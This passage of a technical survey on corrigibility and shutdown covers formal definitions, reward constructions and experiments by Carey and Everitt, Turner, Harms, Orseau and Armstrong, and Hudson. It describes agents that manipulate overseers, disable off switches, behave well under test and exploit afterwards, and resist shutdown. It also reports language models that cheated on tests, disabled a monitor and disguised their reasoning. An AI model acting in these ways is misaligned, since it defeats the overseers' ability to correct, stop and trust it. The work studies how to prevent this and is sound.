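The running example in Carey and Everitt's paper shows the difference between serving an overseer and obeying her. A user is equally likely to value a conversation with a chatbot or to dislike it. Continuing is worth 1 to her if she values it and −1 if she dislikes it, and stopping is worth 0. She asks the chatbot to stop exactly when she dislikes the conversation, unless it manipulates her, in which case she asks it to stop exactly when she values the conversation. The chatbot can then do what she asks or the opposite.

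| Policy | Present user's average | Average for a user who just wants to be obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave her alone and invert | −0.5 | −1 |
| Manipulate and obey | −0.5 | 1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 0.5 | −1 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 |

"Manipulate and invert" serves the present user as well as honest obedience does. The chatbot gets her to ask for the wrong thing, works out what she really wants, and does that. Carey and Everitt call an agent like this shutdown aligned, which means that

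E[V | i] < E[V_off | i] implies P(shutdown | i) = 1.

Shutdown alignment is the vigilance condition with the agent's shutdown in place of the overseer's press of the shutdown button. A cautious, shutdown-aligned agent also provably guarantees a non-negative expected outcome. It doesn't need constant supervision, because it can shut down without being told to.

Suppose the user's goal changes and she only wants to be obeyed, so she gets 1 if the chatbot does what she asks and −1 if it doesn't. The manipulation still reverses her requests, and the inverting chatbot disobeys all of them, so she gets −1. Shutting it down regardless of her requests would give her 0 on average, because she would have asked for shutdown half the time. The chatbot therefore obstructs her, although it was shutdown aligned before her goal changed.

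The manipulated user of this chatbot counts as vigilant both before and after the change, because the chatbot stops by itself whenever she dislikes the conversation, so she never needs to press the button. The chatbot is not obedient, however, because it continues under do(B = 1). In "manipulate and obey", the chatbot is obedient because it does whatever the user asks, but she is not vigilant because she doesn't ask it to stop when she should.

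An agent that knows more than its overseer may have good reason not to defer to her. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an AI shares a human's goals but has private information. Even when the human is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Limited communication between the two can make the AI defer less. These results depend on the AI having the right goal, whereas non-obstruction protects an overseer whose goal differs from the one the agent has in mind.

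Theorem 10 gives conditions under which a shutdown-aligned agent must ensure that its overseer is vigilant and obey every request that actually occurs. It assumes that the agent is cautious, controls whether it shuts down, and does not always shut down. It also assumes that, whenever the overseer has pressed the button or is not vigilant, the agent cannot rule out that shutdown is the better option. The inverting chatbot does not meet this last condition, because it can tell from the reversed request exactly what the user wants.

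### What the guarantee requires

Carey and Everitt describe an algorithm that maximises a task utility subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. It works by construction whenever some policy meets all three conditions, but checking vigilance and caution requires V, the overseer's true utility. They admit that this is awkward, since anyone who had V could build an agent to maximise it. People want corrigible agents because they are likely to make mistakes when they write down what they want.

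They suggest approximations instead. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer, which might help her stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution. The definition of obedience does not refer to V, but it still requires a definition of shutdown, and shutdown is hard to define for a system that runs an electricity network or has handed its work to other agents.

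In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi objects that the framework's need for an explicit measure of human utility limits its practical use. His own agent can run without one, but his proof that the agent benefits people relies on Proposition 6 and its assumptions.

Theorem 14 also requires certainty. A single lapse in obedience or vigilance, however unlikely, is enough to make the agent obstruct somebody, because the proof can choose a goal that makes the lapse as costly as necessary. Certainty is not needed if there is a limit to the harm. Suppose a failure costs the overseer at most M, and she averages g when nothing fails. Her overall average is then non-negative as long as the probability of failure is at most

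g / (M + g).

With g = 1, the agent can fail in one run out of 100 if M is 99, and in about one run out of a million if M is a million. Nayebi derives a bound of this form for an agent that learns its rewards imperfectly. The bound allows some disobedience, but he still has to assume vigilance to ensure that g is not negative.

Theorem 14 also depends heavily on its restriction to changes that preserve vigilance. Suppose a chatbot's flattery has no effect on its present user but would stop a lonely one from ending conversations that harm her. The present user is vigilant and the chatbot obeys her, so it meets both of the theorem's conditions. If she became lonely, she would no longer press the button when she should. The theorem excludes that change because it does not preserve vigilance, so the chatbot still counts as non-obstructive. Obedience under intervention carries over to every rule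 the user might follow, but a tester has to check vigilance again for each new user. Carey and Everitt accept that an agent is shutdown instructable only relative to a particular person and interaction.

Someone might also want a narrower guarantee. Carey and Everitt note that designers may have to limit the control of users who make harmful requests. Thorstad requires an agent to obey shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, because stopping is not always desirable. The version he discusses most requires obedience only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent could meet that requirement and still ignore an overseer who wanted to stop it for any lesser reason.

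## Objectives that reward responsiveness to possible overseers

Non-obstruction is a test of an agent against different hypothetical overseers. Some researchers have tried to quantify how responsive an agent is to its possible overseers, so that the agent could maximise that quantity or a designer could at least measure it. Alexander Turner proposed one formula in 2021, and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed another in 2024. Turner also argued that a simpler objective, a utility function over outcomes alone, can't give an agent an incentive to stay correctable.

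### Why a ranking of outcomes is not enough

*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (Turner, 2021) describes an agent that acts for ten steps and whose reward depends only on whether it finishes at A, B or C. If it disables correction on its first move, it can finish at any of the three. Otherwise, people replace its policy with one that leads to A. "VNM" refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent with consistent preferences between lotteries acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function.

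Suppose finishing at A is worth 3, at B 1 and at C 5. Allowing correction yields 3 and disabling it yields 5, so the agent disables it. In general, the agent has no reason to disable correction only if

R(A) ≥ max(R(A), R(B), R(C)),

where R is the reward. In other words, people can send the agent to A only if A was already its favorite. Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible if at least one of its best policies allows correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. Strict corrigibility is impossible here, because R(A) can't be greater than a maximum that includes it. For the agent to be even weakly corrigible whichever place people choose, all three rewards must be equal, and then it has no goal.

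The designer could add 10 to the agent's reward whenever it finishes in a corrected state. The agent would then get 13 for going to A under correction and at most 5 for disabling correction, so it would leave people free to correct it. But suppose people see no need to correct the agent, and it can manipulate them into correcting it. Manipulating them yields at least 11, and leaving them alone yields at most 5. A fixed reward for shutdown has the same problem. A corrigible agent's choice has to depend on what people would have chosen by themselves, and a ranking of final outcomes doesn't change with that.

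One reader gave a shorter argument about an agent in a hallway, where a switch tells the agent which end to head for. Somebody flips the switch from right to left, then flips it back. An obedient agent turns around twice and passes the same spot several times. An agent that cared only about where it finished, and knew about both flips in advance, would have no reason to turn around.

### Adding histories, policies and counterfactuals

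Other readers pointed out that the proof depends on what the utility function takes as input. A utility function over whole histories, including the agent's own actions, can assign 0 to every history in which the agent disables correction. Turner agreed that this mostly works in his example, but considered it a hack because it just bans the bad action. Manipulation can also still be optimal, tied with not manipulating. Suppose people will correct the agent at the second step anyway, but the agent could manipulate them into it at the first step and then erase their memory of the manipulation. An agent that cares only about results would be indifferent between manipulating them and leaving them alone.

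Histories also leave out what would have happened otherwise. In a comment on Turner's post, tailcalled argued that "humans have control over the AI" is a causal claim, so a utility function can't express it without assigning values to counterfactuals. In the failing task from the first section, the agent that obeyed its button and the one that ignored it produced identical histories with the original overseer, so any utility function over histories gives them the same score. A utility function over policies can score them differently, but any behavior maximises some such function, so using one isn't informative by itself and the designer still has to choose which counterfactuals matter.

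Turner's earlier method, attainable utility preservation, makes one such choice. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of side goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose there are three side goals, each worth 1 if the agent can reach a particular place. If people would correct the agent when it does nothing, it would get stuck at A, where it can achieve only one of the three. Disabling correction would let it achieve all three, an average change of 2/3. With a penalty weight above 3, the penalty exceeds the 2 units of reward that the agent gains by going to C instead of A. If people weren't going to correct the agent, it would instead be penalised for manipulating them into correcting it. The agent's preferences therefore depend on what would happen by default, and a fixed ranking of outcomes can't represent that dependence. Turner says the method works only in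 a narrow range of situations, such as when an inactive agent is about to be shut down.

This argument may matter little in practice. Harms gives the example of an agent that should eat apples in a small grid world without ever coming within five squares of a flag. This goal concerns the route as well as the final state, yet he expects it would be easy to build an agent that pursues it. In 2023, Turner added a note calling his post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks he confused reward, which training uses to adjust a network, with the goals that the trained network ends up having. The proof still applies when a designer specifies an agent's utility function directly, as most of the designs in earlier sections assume.

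### How far the overseer can change the agent's policy

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, measures how much an overseer's choice of policy determines the policy that the AI later follows. The measure is

max over p of I(π_t^H ; π_n^AI | s_t, π_t^AI).

Here π_t^H is the human's policy now, π_n^AI is the AI's policy at a later time n, and s_t is the current state of the world. I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another. The maximum is over probability distributions p on the policies that the human can think of. Turner adapted the idea from "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its surroundings.

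Suppose the overseer can type any of four new policies into a terminal. If the AI always adopts the one she types, the measure is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of four. If the AI overrides her a quarter of the time, keeping its old policy instead, the measure falls to 1.5 bits. If it disables the terminal, the measure is 0. Persuasion doesn't lower the measure as long as she could have followed a policy of ignoring it.

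The formula varies the overseer's whole policy, using whichever distribution over policies gives the highest figure, regardless of how she is likely to behave. This is an intervention because the formula imposes a policy on her while holding the state of the world fixed. Her policy therefore provides no evidence about how the AI's work is going.

The measure counts distinguishable changes, whether or not they are good. Turner acknowledges that an AI that reliably installed the opposite of what the overseer typed could score as well as an obedient one. An AI that killed the overseer just before adopting the policy she had asked for could also score as well.

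Tailcalled worried about how an AI would behave if it tried to maximise the measure. To stay free to find further ways of being modified, it would start by letting the overseer change things that made no difference, such as its response to situations that never arise. It could also offer her real control on terms she would never accept, such as first entering a torture chamber. The formula would count this as control because it takes the maximum over everything she could do, regardless of what she would do.

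Another reader imagined 10^30 good policies and 10^50 bad ones. Free choice among the good policies scores about 100 bits and among the bad ones about 166, so an AI that offers the overseer only bad policies scores higher than one that offers only good ones. The reader suggested weighting changes by how likely she is to want them, and policies by how hard they are for her to find and adopt. Turner replied that he was offering a measurement of one aspect of corrigibility, not a solution, and he warns in his post that it would be unsafe for a capable AI to optimise the measure.

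### Whether outcomes depend on what she does

Harms, who calls the overseer the "principal", compares outcomes by how well they serve various values she might have. Let x be the state of everything that influences her values, and let Q be a fixed distribution over possible values. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, independently from Q. Her power is

E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Her actual values are v′ in both terms. In the first term, she acts as somebody with the values v would, and the outcome is d. In the second, she acts on v′, and the outcome is d′. The formula scores both outcomes by v, so it measures how much better the outcome is by that standard when her action expresses v than when it expresses v′.

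This formula intervenes on both her values and her actions. Harms fixes x before he varies her values, so that her values can't reveal anything about what shaped them. Otherwise an AI could pick a random number and use it to decide both what to do and what values to give her. Anyone who learned her values could then infer that the AI had satisfied them, although she had no influence on the AI.

For example, suppose that under Q she is equally likely to want the agent to carry on or to stop. She gets 1 if it does what she wants and 0 otherwise, and she presses the button if and only if she wants it to stop.

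| Agent | How often she gets what she wants | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Always | 1 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Ignores her and carries on | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |
| Guesses her values and serves them unasked | Always | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |
| Does the opposite of what she asks | Never | 0 | 0.5 | **−0.5** |

The agent in the third row always gives her what she wants, but she has no power over it, since it would carry on if she pressed the button by mistake. Harms makes the same point with a queen whose servants bring her meals. On a scale where food is worth between −100 and 100, her power is about 31 when they bring what she orders 70 percent of the time and about 57 when they always do. It drops to 0 when they read her body language and bring her favorite food whatever she orders. Harms adds that a machine that is sure it knows her desires better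 than she does may refuse to shut down when she tells it to.

An agent can't raise its score by forcing the overseer to make a convenient request. If it makes her press the button whatever her values are, her action is the same in both terms and her power is 0.

### Protecting her values

Q has to be fixed in advance. If the formula used her real probabilities instead, and she was 90 percent likely to want the agent to carry on, an obedient agent would score 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. It could raise this score to 0.5 by making her values as random as a coin toss. Harms avoids this by giving simpler values more weight in Q, and admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

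But a fixed Q gives the agent no reason to leave her real values alone, so Harms multiplies by a second factor:

corrigibility(π) = [expected power under π − expected power under π₀] × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Here π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and sim is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the distributions of her actual values are under the two policies. This counterfactual changes the agent's policy, not the overseer's actions.

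In a single round, the agent is obedient in a sensible way. Even if it is almost sure that the overseer wants it to shut down, it waits for her to say so, because shutting down early would leave it unable to respond to any other request. But the similarity factor discourages it from discussing the history of philosophy with her, since this might change her values. The factor also stops the agent from protecting her from other people's manipulation. And if the owners of an inactive agent would have replaced it with an AI that brainwashed her, the real agent has a reason to brainwash her in the same way.

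Harms found further problems when he extended the formula to many rounds. If the agent gives every moment equal weight, it may refuse to shut down because the overseer's future self might need a powerful, obedient agent. It would also keep serving the past self who asked for paperclips, however often she later said she had changed her mind. He suggested giving most weight to the present moment, and comparing her values with what they would be if the agent froze for a minute rather than if it did nothing forever. An agent scored this way could build her a fortress against manipulators if she asked for one, because a minute's pause would barely change her values. Nobody has shown that this version works over long periods.

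### The minus sign

In late 2025, Harms announced that his formula contained a much worse mistake. It rewards an agent for ruining the world.

Suppose the example has a third outcome, ruin, which is worth −10 whatever her values are. Suppose also that the agent can see her values, and that it ruins everything if they match what she asks for and otherwise obeys her request. In the first term, v and v′ match half the time, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5. In the second term, she always acts on her actual values, so the two always match and the average is −10. Her power is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, eleven times as much as under the obedient agent. If ruin were worth −100, her power would be 50.5.

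In reality people mostly act on their own values, so this agent would ruin nearly everything. It would obey her only in the imagined cases where she asks for something she doesn't want. Harms had expected the comparison between values to keep the agent obedient, and he said none of his readers had noticed the problem either. He found it while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. In 2024 he had raised the related worry that an agent could increase her power by making the outcomes that one set of values favors as bad as possible for people with other values.

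He considered two repairs. One drops the second term and keeps only E[v(d)]. The other keeps both terms but draws a third set of values, so that her action no longer has to match her actual values in either term.

| Agent | Original formula | Second term dropped | Third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins everything if she asks for what she wants | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.25 |
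| Obeys, but makes the result worth −10 to anyone who wanted the opposite | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Both repairs deal with the agent in the second row. The third row is the case Harms worried about in 2024, and only dropping the second term removes the reward for that kind of spite. Even then, spite doesn't lower the agent's score. Dropping the term also has a drawback: if her request is ambiguous, the agent does best by serving whatever most values in Q favor, which could mean gathering power until she makes herself clear. Harms recommended neither repair and kept the formula only as a cautionary tale.

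Harms still supports the broader approach, which he and Potham described earlier in 2025 in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*. They propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. The mistake leaves that proposal without a formula for what the models should maximise, but doesn't refute it. In the 2025 correction, Harms also became more pessimistic about developers' chances of noticing and fixing an imperfect agent's faults in time.

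### Other measures of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces channel-capacity empowerment, Turner's starting point, with a measure of people's ability to attain a wide range of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the power of many people into a single objective, which is intended to produce corrigibility without a separate rule. When an objective covers many people rather than a single overseer, stopping the agent may give one person more power and another less.

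By contrast, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires that a measure of power not depend on any distribution over reward functions, because the person in question has only one utility function. This avoids choosing an arbitrary Q and having to serve values that nobody holds. But an agent that used such a measure as its objective would need to know her actual utility function, as Carey and Everitt's algorithm does.

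## Counterfactuals in reinforcement learning and in trained models

The designs described so far give an agent an objective and assume that the agent uses it to plan. Many AI systems instead learn by trial and error, and nobody gives them an explicit clause about the overseer pressing the button. But an interruption during training still affects what the agent learns, in a way that depends on the training rule. A developer who chooses a training rule therefore also chooses an interpretation of "if I am interrupted", perhaps without noticing.

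### Interrupting a robot while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. When it rains on the robot, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, and it earns nothing. A robot that treats the interruptions as part of its task learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it outside. Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that would learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt them again.

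They began by treating an interruption as a forced action. A separate policy takes over the robot for a while, and in the training data it looks as though the robot itself had decided to stop. Two standard learning algorithms respond to this in different ways. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the entry for that step towards a target:

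- Q-learning: r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and s′ is the next state. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in s′. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the robot actually takes there, even if somebody forced that action.

Suppose the robot makes one choice a day and rewards are not discounted. Staying inside is worth 0.6. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning values going outside at 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa averages the values of the actions that occurred and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The Q-learning robot therefore goes outside, and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

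This depends on how the designers record the interruption. If they recorded it as an occasional failure when the robot tries to carry a box, carrying a box would be worth 0.5, and the Q-learning robot would stay indoors too.

Q-learning thus calculates what would happen if every later interruption were switched off, as under do(B = 0). It counts interrupted runs as often as they actually occur and values each by what the robot could have achieved from the state it had reached. An agent whose correction function is computed at the moment of the press maximises the same sum. Sarsa involves no counterfactual, since it learns what happens with the robot's actual overseer.

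Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data amounts to conditioning on B = 0. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that this is likely to introduce a bias, as conditioning did in the failing task.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and gave a counterexample for Sarsa. In their example, an agent with γ = 0.5 can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. It can also use a second state and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but an operator may interrupt it there and make it earn 0 for that step. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the second option is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay put and keeps doing so even if the interruptions stop, so it permanently loses 0.2. A small change, called "Safe Sarsa", fixes this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the target instead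 of the one the operator forced.

For this guarantee to hold, Orseau and Armstrong make some interruptions fail on purpose, most often early in training. If the operator always interrupted the robot in some state, the robot would never learn what its other actions there were worth. The failure rate falls as the robot learns. Under one of their schedules, the robot ignores up to one interruption in ten on its hundredth visit to a state, and up to one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. Deliberate failures are a strange feature in a safety device, and the paper lists schedules that reduce the rate faster as an open question.

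Orseau and Armstrong also left open the problem of planned interruptions, which matters more for corrigibility and which they thought might need a completely different solution. If an operator switches a machine off every night at two, the machine ought to put its work in order beforehand, but an agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

### Which algorithms resist an override

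*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this work to other algorithms and kinds of interference. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The paper adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent ends up performing action a in state s when its policy is π, and calls the resulting model a modified-action Markov decision process. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who tests how the agent behaves in other states before letting it act. It can also represent a faulty motor, or damage that the agent does to itself.

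An agent could avoid overrides by steering towards states where they are rarer, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch, or by adjusting its policy so that the overseer sees nothing to object to. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning does neither in the long run, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This is because its update target combines the reward that followed the performed action with the best value available from the next state, and does not include P_A. Overrides change only how often each entry in the table is updated.

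An algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest total reward has reason both to avoid supervised states and to disguise its policy. Sarsa has two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa, which matches Safe Sarsa, ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa, the standard kind, allows for overrides at later steps but assumes that its present action will go through, so it may avoid supervised states but has no reason to disguise its policy. Other researchers had suspected that on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, allow for overrides, while off-policy algorithms, which learn about a different policy, ignore them. That explanation is wrong, because virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

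In the main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a job in a simulation and doing it in reality. In the simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for doing the job honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, it gets 2 for doing the job honestly and 3 for exploiting the flaw. Before a real job, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent gets −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it did not choose. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and all 100 runs of any given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the experiment.

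| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (searches for total reward) | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | **2.7** |

An honest agent that chose reality would average 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well in the test and badly afterwards, like the earlier section's agent with a disguised loophole. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because the supervisor catches it every time and learns that the reward is flawed.

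They also used two small environments that Jan Leike, Everitt and colleagues published in 2017. In one, the agent can disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa generally left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. The first two algorithms ignore the effect of drunkenness in the same way that they ignore other overrides. A designer can get the right behavior in both environments by recording the action that the drunken agent intended instead of the one it performed, so that the randomness counts as part of the world. The designer must therefore decide in advance, for each kind of interference, whether the agent should take it into account.

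*Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the previous year's model as a causal graph in which the agent's decision affects the world only through a second variable, the possibly overridden decision. The graph makes explicit that the agent sees the state when it decides, but not the result of the override.

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa cover agents that store a separate number for every state and action. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that no computer could run. Developers mostly train language models with methods that adjust the policy directly according to reward. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible, and the evolution strategy's results are not encouraging. Later researchers have therefore worked more on the reward than on the algorithm. Carissa Cullen and colleagues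 (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, reward an agent for choosing short and long runs equally often and for collecting as many coins as it can at each length. Their agents scored close to the maximum on both in small grid worlds, though Thorstad's objection about lost performance applies to them.

### A goal that survives or doesn't

Rubi Hudson also changes the reward. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025, revised August 2026), he turns almost any goal into a version that gives an agent no reason to resist updates. An update here is any change to the agent's goal that people send through a designated channel, and shutdown is one such change.

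Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive such updates in any subset of future states. In his model, a state consists of the agent's goal and everything else. Let P be the real probabilities of moving between states. For a set of states C, let P_C be the same probabilities, except that an update sent from a state in C leaves the agent with its old goal. A goal is corrigible if P and P_C give the same set of best actions for every C.

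Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target. The direct path crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time, but the agent can first press a button that disables the tile, which reduces its reward by 1. If the agent has to obey requests, the direct path has an expected reward of 5 and the detour 9, so the detour is best. If the agent's goal were guaranteed to survive, the direct path would have an expected reward of 10 and would be best instead. Because the best action changes, the goal is not corrigible.

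The words "any subset" matter because a test that covered all cases at once could miss an agent's interest in its goal surviving. For example, an agent might have to choose between two corridors, each worth 10 if its goal survives and 0 if it doesn't, with an even chance of an update in each. The agent has no preference between them, and it would still have none if its goal were safe in both. But if its goal were safe in only one corridor, it would take that one.

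This definition intervenes at the end of the causal chain. The overseer still sends her request for her usual reasons, and the request still affects the rest of the world, but the goal does not change.

### Scoring an action as if the agent refused

To construct a corrigible goal from an ordinary one, G, Hudson makes four changes:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse updates. Every action a now comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses any update that arrives during the action, and a₁, which accepts it.
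2. The reward for either version is the value of a₀ under the original goal.
3. Choosing a₁ earns a small bonus, δ.
4. The agent cares only about the reward for its present action, which it receives after choosing the action and before carrying it out.

The new reward is therefore

R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0,

where Q_G(s, a₀) is the total reward that the original goal would yield if the agent refused updates during this action and went on pursuing that goal for as long as it had it. With δ = 0.1, the example with the tile and the button looks like this:

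| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight, accept | 5 | **10.1** |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Letting the agent refuse a request without losing reward matters because it then has no reason to give up reward to prevent one. If the designers banned refusal, the agent would press the button. The short horizon matters because an agent that added up its rewards over time would lose future rewards by accepting an update, and would again want to avoid the update.

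The agent earns the bonus δ for choosing to accept a request, whether or not one ever comes, so it gains nothing by causing one. Any positive δ makes the same action best, even if the target's value changes, whereas the fixed shutdown payoff from the second section had to lie within a narrow range.

Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible and doesn't reduce performance up to the first request. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. He also proved that the agent doesn't object to somebody stopping an action halfway through.

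The earlier designs use the value the task would have if the overseer did not press the button. Hudson instead uses the value it would have if the agent refused the press. Since refusing is a real option, this is an ordinary action value, which a training process can estimate by having the agent refuse occasionally. This requires no model of why the overseer presses. The agent gains nothing from the arm that presses on tails, because refusing the press does not reverse a lost toss. It also would not buy the ticket that pays if the button fails to match the overseer's action, because the button still registers her presses when the agent refuses.

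However, the agent plans for a future in which it carries on after a press. In the failing task, it would prepare the recovery plan in every run and never use it, as a causally indifferent agent does.

The overseer's reaction to a refusal is a more serious problem. If she would respond by cutting the power, as in the power-switch case, the task is worth only 5 under refusal. Locking the room that contains the power switch, or persuading her not to ask, raises this to 9. The agent would do one of these things and then accept any request it received. It would still meet Hudson's definition, since whether its goal survives an update makes no difference to its choice. For the construction to work as intended, refusing must not reduce the task's value in any way, including through how people respond.

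### Experiments with grids and language models

Hudson tested the method on a grid with two shutdown tiles, one an authorised channel and the other not. Each sends a signal with probability 0.9, and each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unauthorised tile, cross the authorised one and accept a shutdown if one comes. He trained a small neural network 64 times in each of five ways. With both tiles active, the trained agents behaved as follows:

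| Training | Accepted an authorised shutdown | Reached the goal | Disabled the authorised tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 4 of 64 | 56 | 7 |
| Small reward for shutting down | 4 | 55 | 7 |
| Large reward for shutting down | 6 | 55 | 7 |
| No option to refuse | 0 | 31 | 40 |
| Corrigibility transformation | **57** | 7 | 2 |

The 57 shutdowns are about as many as the tile's 90 percent rate allows. When the authorised tile was inactive, the transformed agent always reached the goal. The poor results of the shutdown rewards may be partly due to the set-up, since every network first trained on 512 runs in which it refused all requests. In theory, a large enough reward should have made the agent keep stepping back onto the tile until a signal came, but no agent learned to do this.

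In a second grid, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. The ordinary agent accepted the update about 5 percent of the time, and the transformed agent accepted it 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on how much fruit there was. An agent with no option to refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked 0.3 supervised fruits per run, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agent. Training agents with a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but these agents accepted only 74 percent of updates where it was scarce. They also often walked past ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit.

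The third experiment changed only the prompts of three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model received 64 programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. The prompt included an instruction to cheat and a warning that the model's code would not run if a monitor detected the plan in its written reasoning.

| Average of the three models | Cannot disable the monitor | Can disable it | Can disable it, with the transformed goal |
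|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | – | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The transformed goal was to "act as though you will disable the monitor" without actually disabling it, so the drop from 73 percent to 1 percent mainly shows that the models followed an instruction. The decline in disguised reasoning is a little more interesting, because the prompt did not forbid it and still mentioned that it could help. But the transformed goal left out the ordinary goal's instruction to pass the tests without getting caught, and nearly all the disguised reasoning came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to work more reliably than prompting, but nobody has yet shown this for a language model.

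### Where the construction can fail

The first weakness, described in a footnote to the paper, is that the agent avoids blocking updates only because blocking them leaves it worse off. If the button in the example lay directly on the path to the target, pressing it would take no extra energy, and the agent would be indifferent. If pressing it also saved 0.1 units of energy, the agent would press it every time. Hudson concludes that designers must make sure that disrupting an update channel leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. This seems feasible for a button, but hard to ensure for everything that might affect whether an overseer notices a problem.

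The basic construction also does not address the stoppable-successor problem. Hudson gives an extended version in which the agent can refuse updates on behalf of the agents it creates, and is penalized for creating any that are not corrigible. The penalty is larger than any possible gain from the task, so the extended version works if the designers can list the actions to penalize. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to others, and suggests that in the short term the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

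Finally, the method depends on an accurate estimate of what would happen after a refusal. In a neural network, one part usually chooses the actions and another, the critic, predicts their value. As the agent learns to accept updates, it stops producing examples of refusal for the critic to learn from. Suppose the critic confuses refusing with accepting, and values the direct path at 5 because the agent so often shuts down on the way. The detour, valued at 9, then looks better, and the agent goes back to disabling the tile. Hudson's remedy is to let some acceptances fail during training. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so the critic can learn about both from those runs.

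A critic trained for accuracy might also favor actions that are easy to predict over actions that are good. Hudson proposes having two critics compete, so that neither gains by steering the agent. The agent can't gain by tampering with the critic, since it receives its reward before the action takes effect. Hudson is less sure that training would produce an agent that cares only about its immediate reward. He thinks it reasonable to treat this short-sightedness as the default, but doesn't claim to be certain about what happens inside a neural network.

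### Shutdown tests of language models

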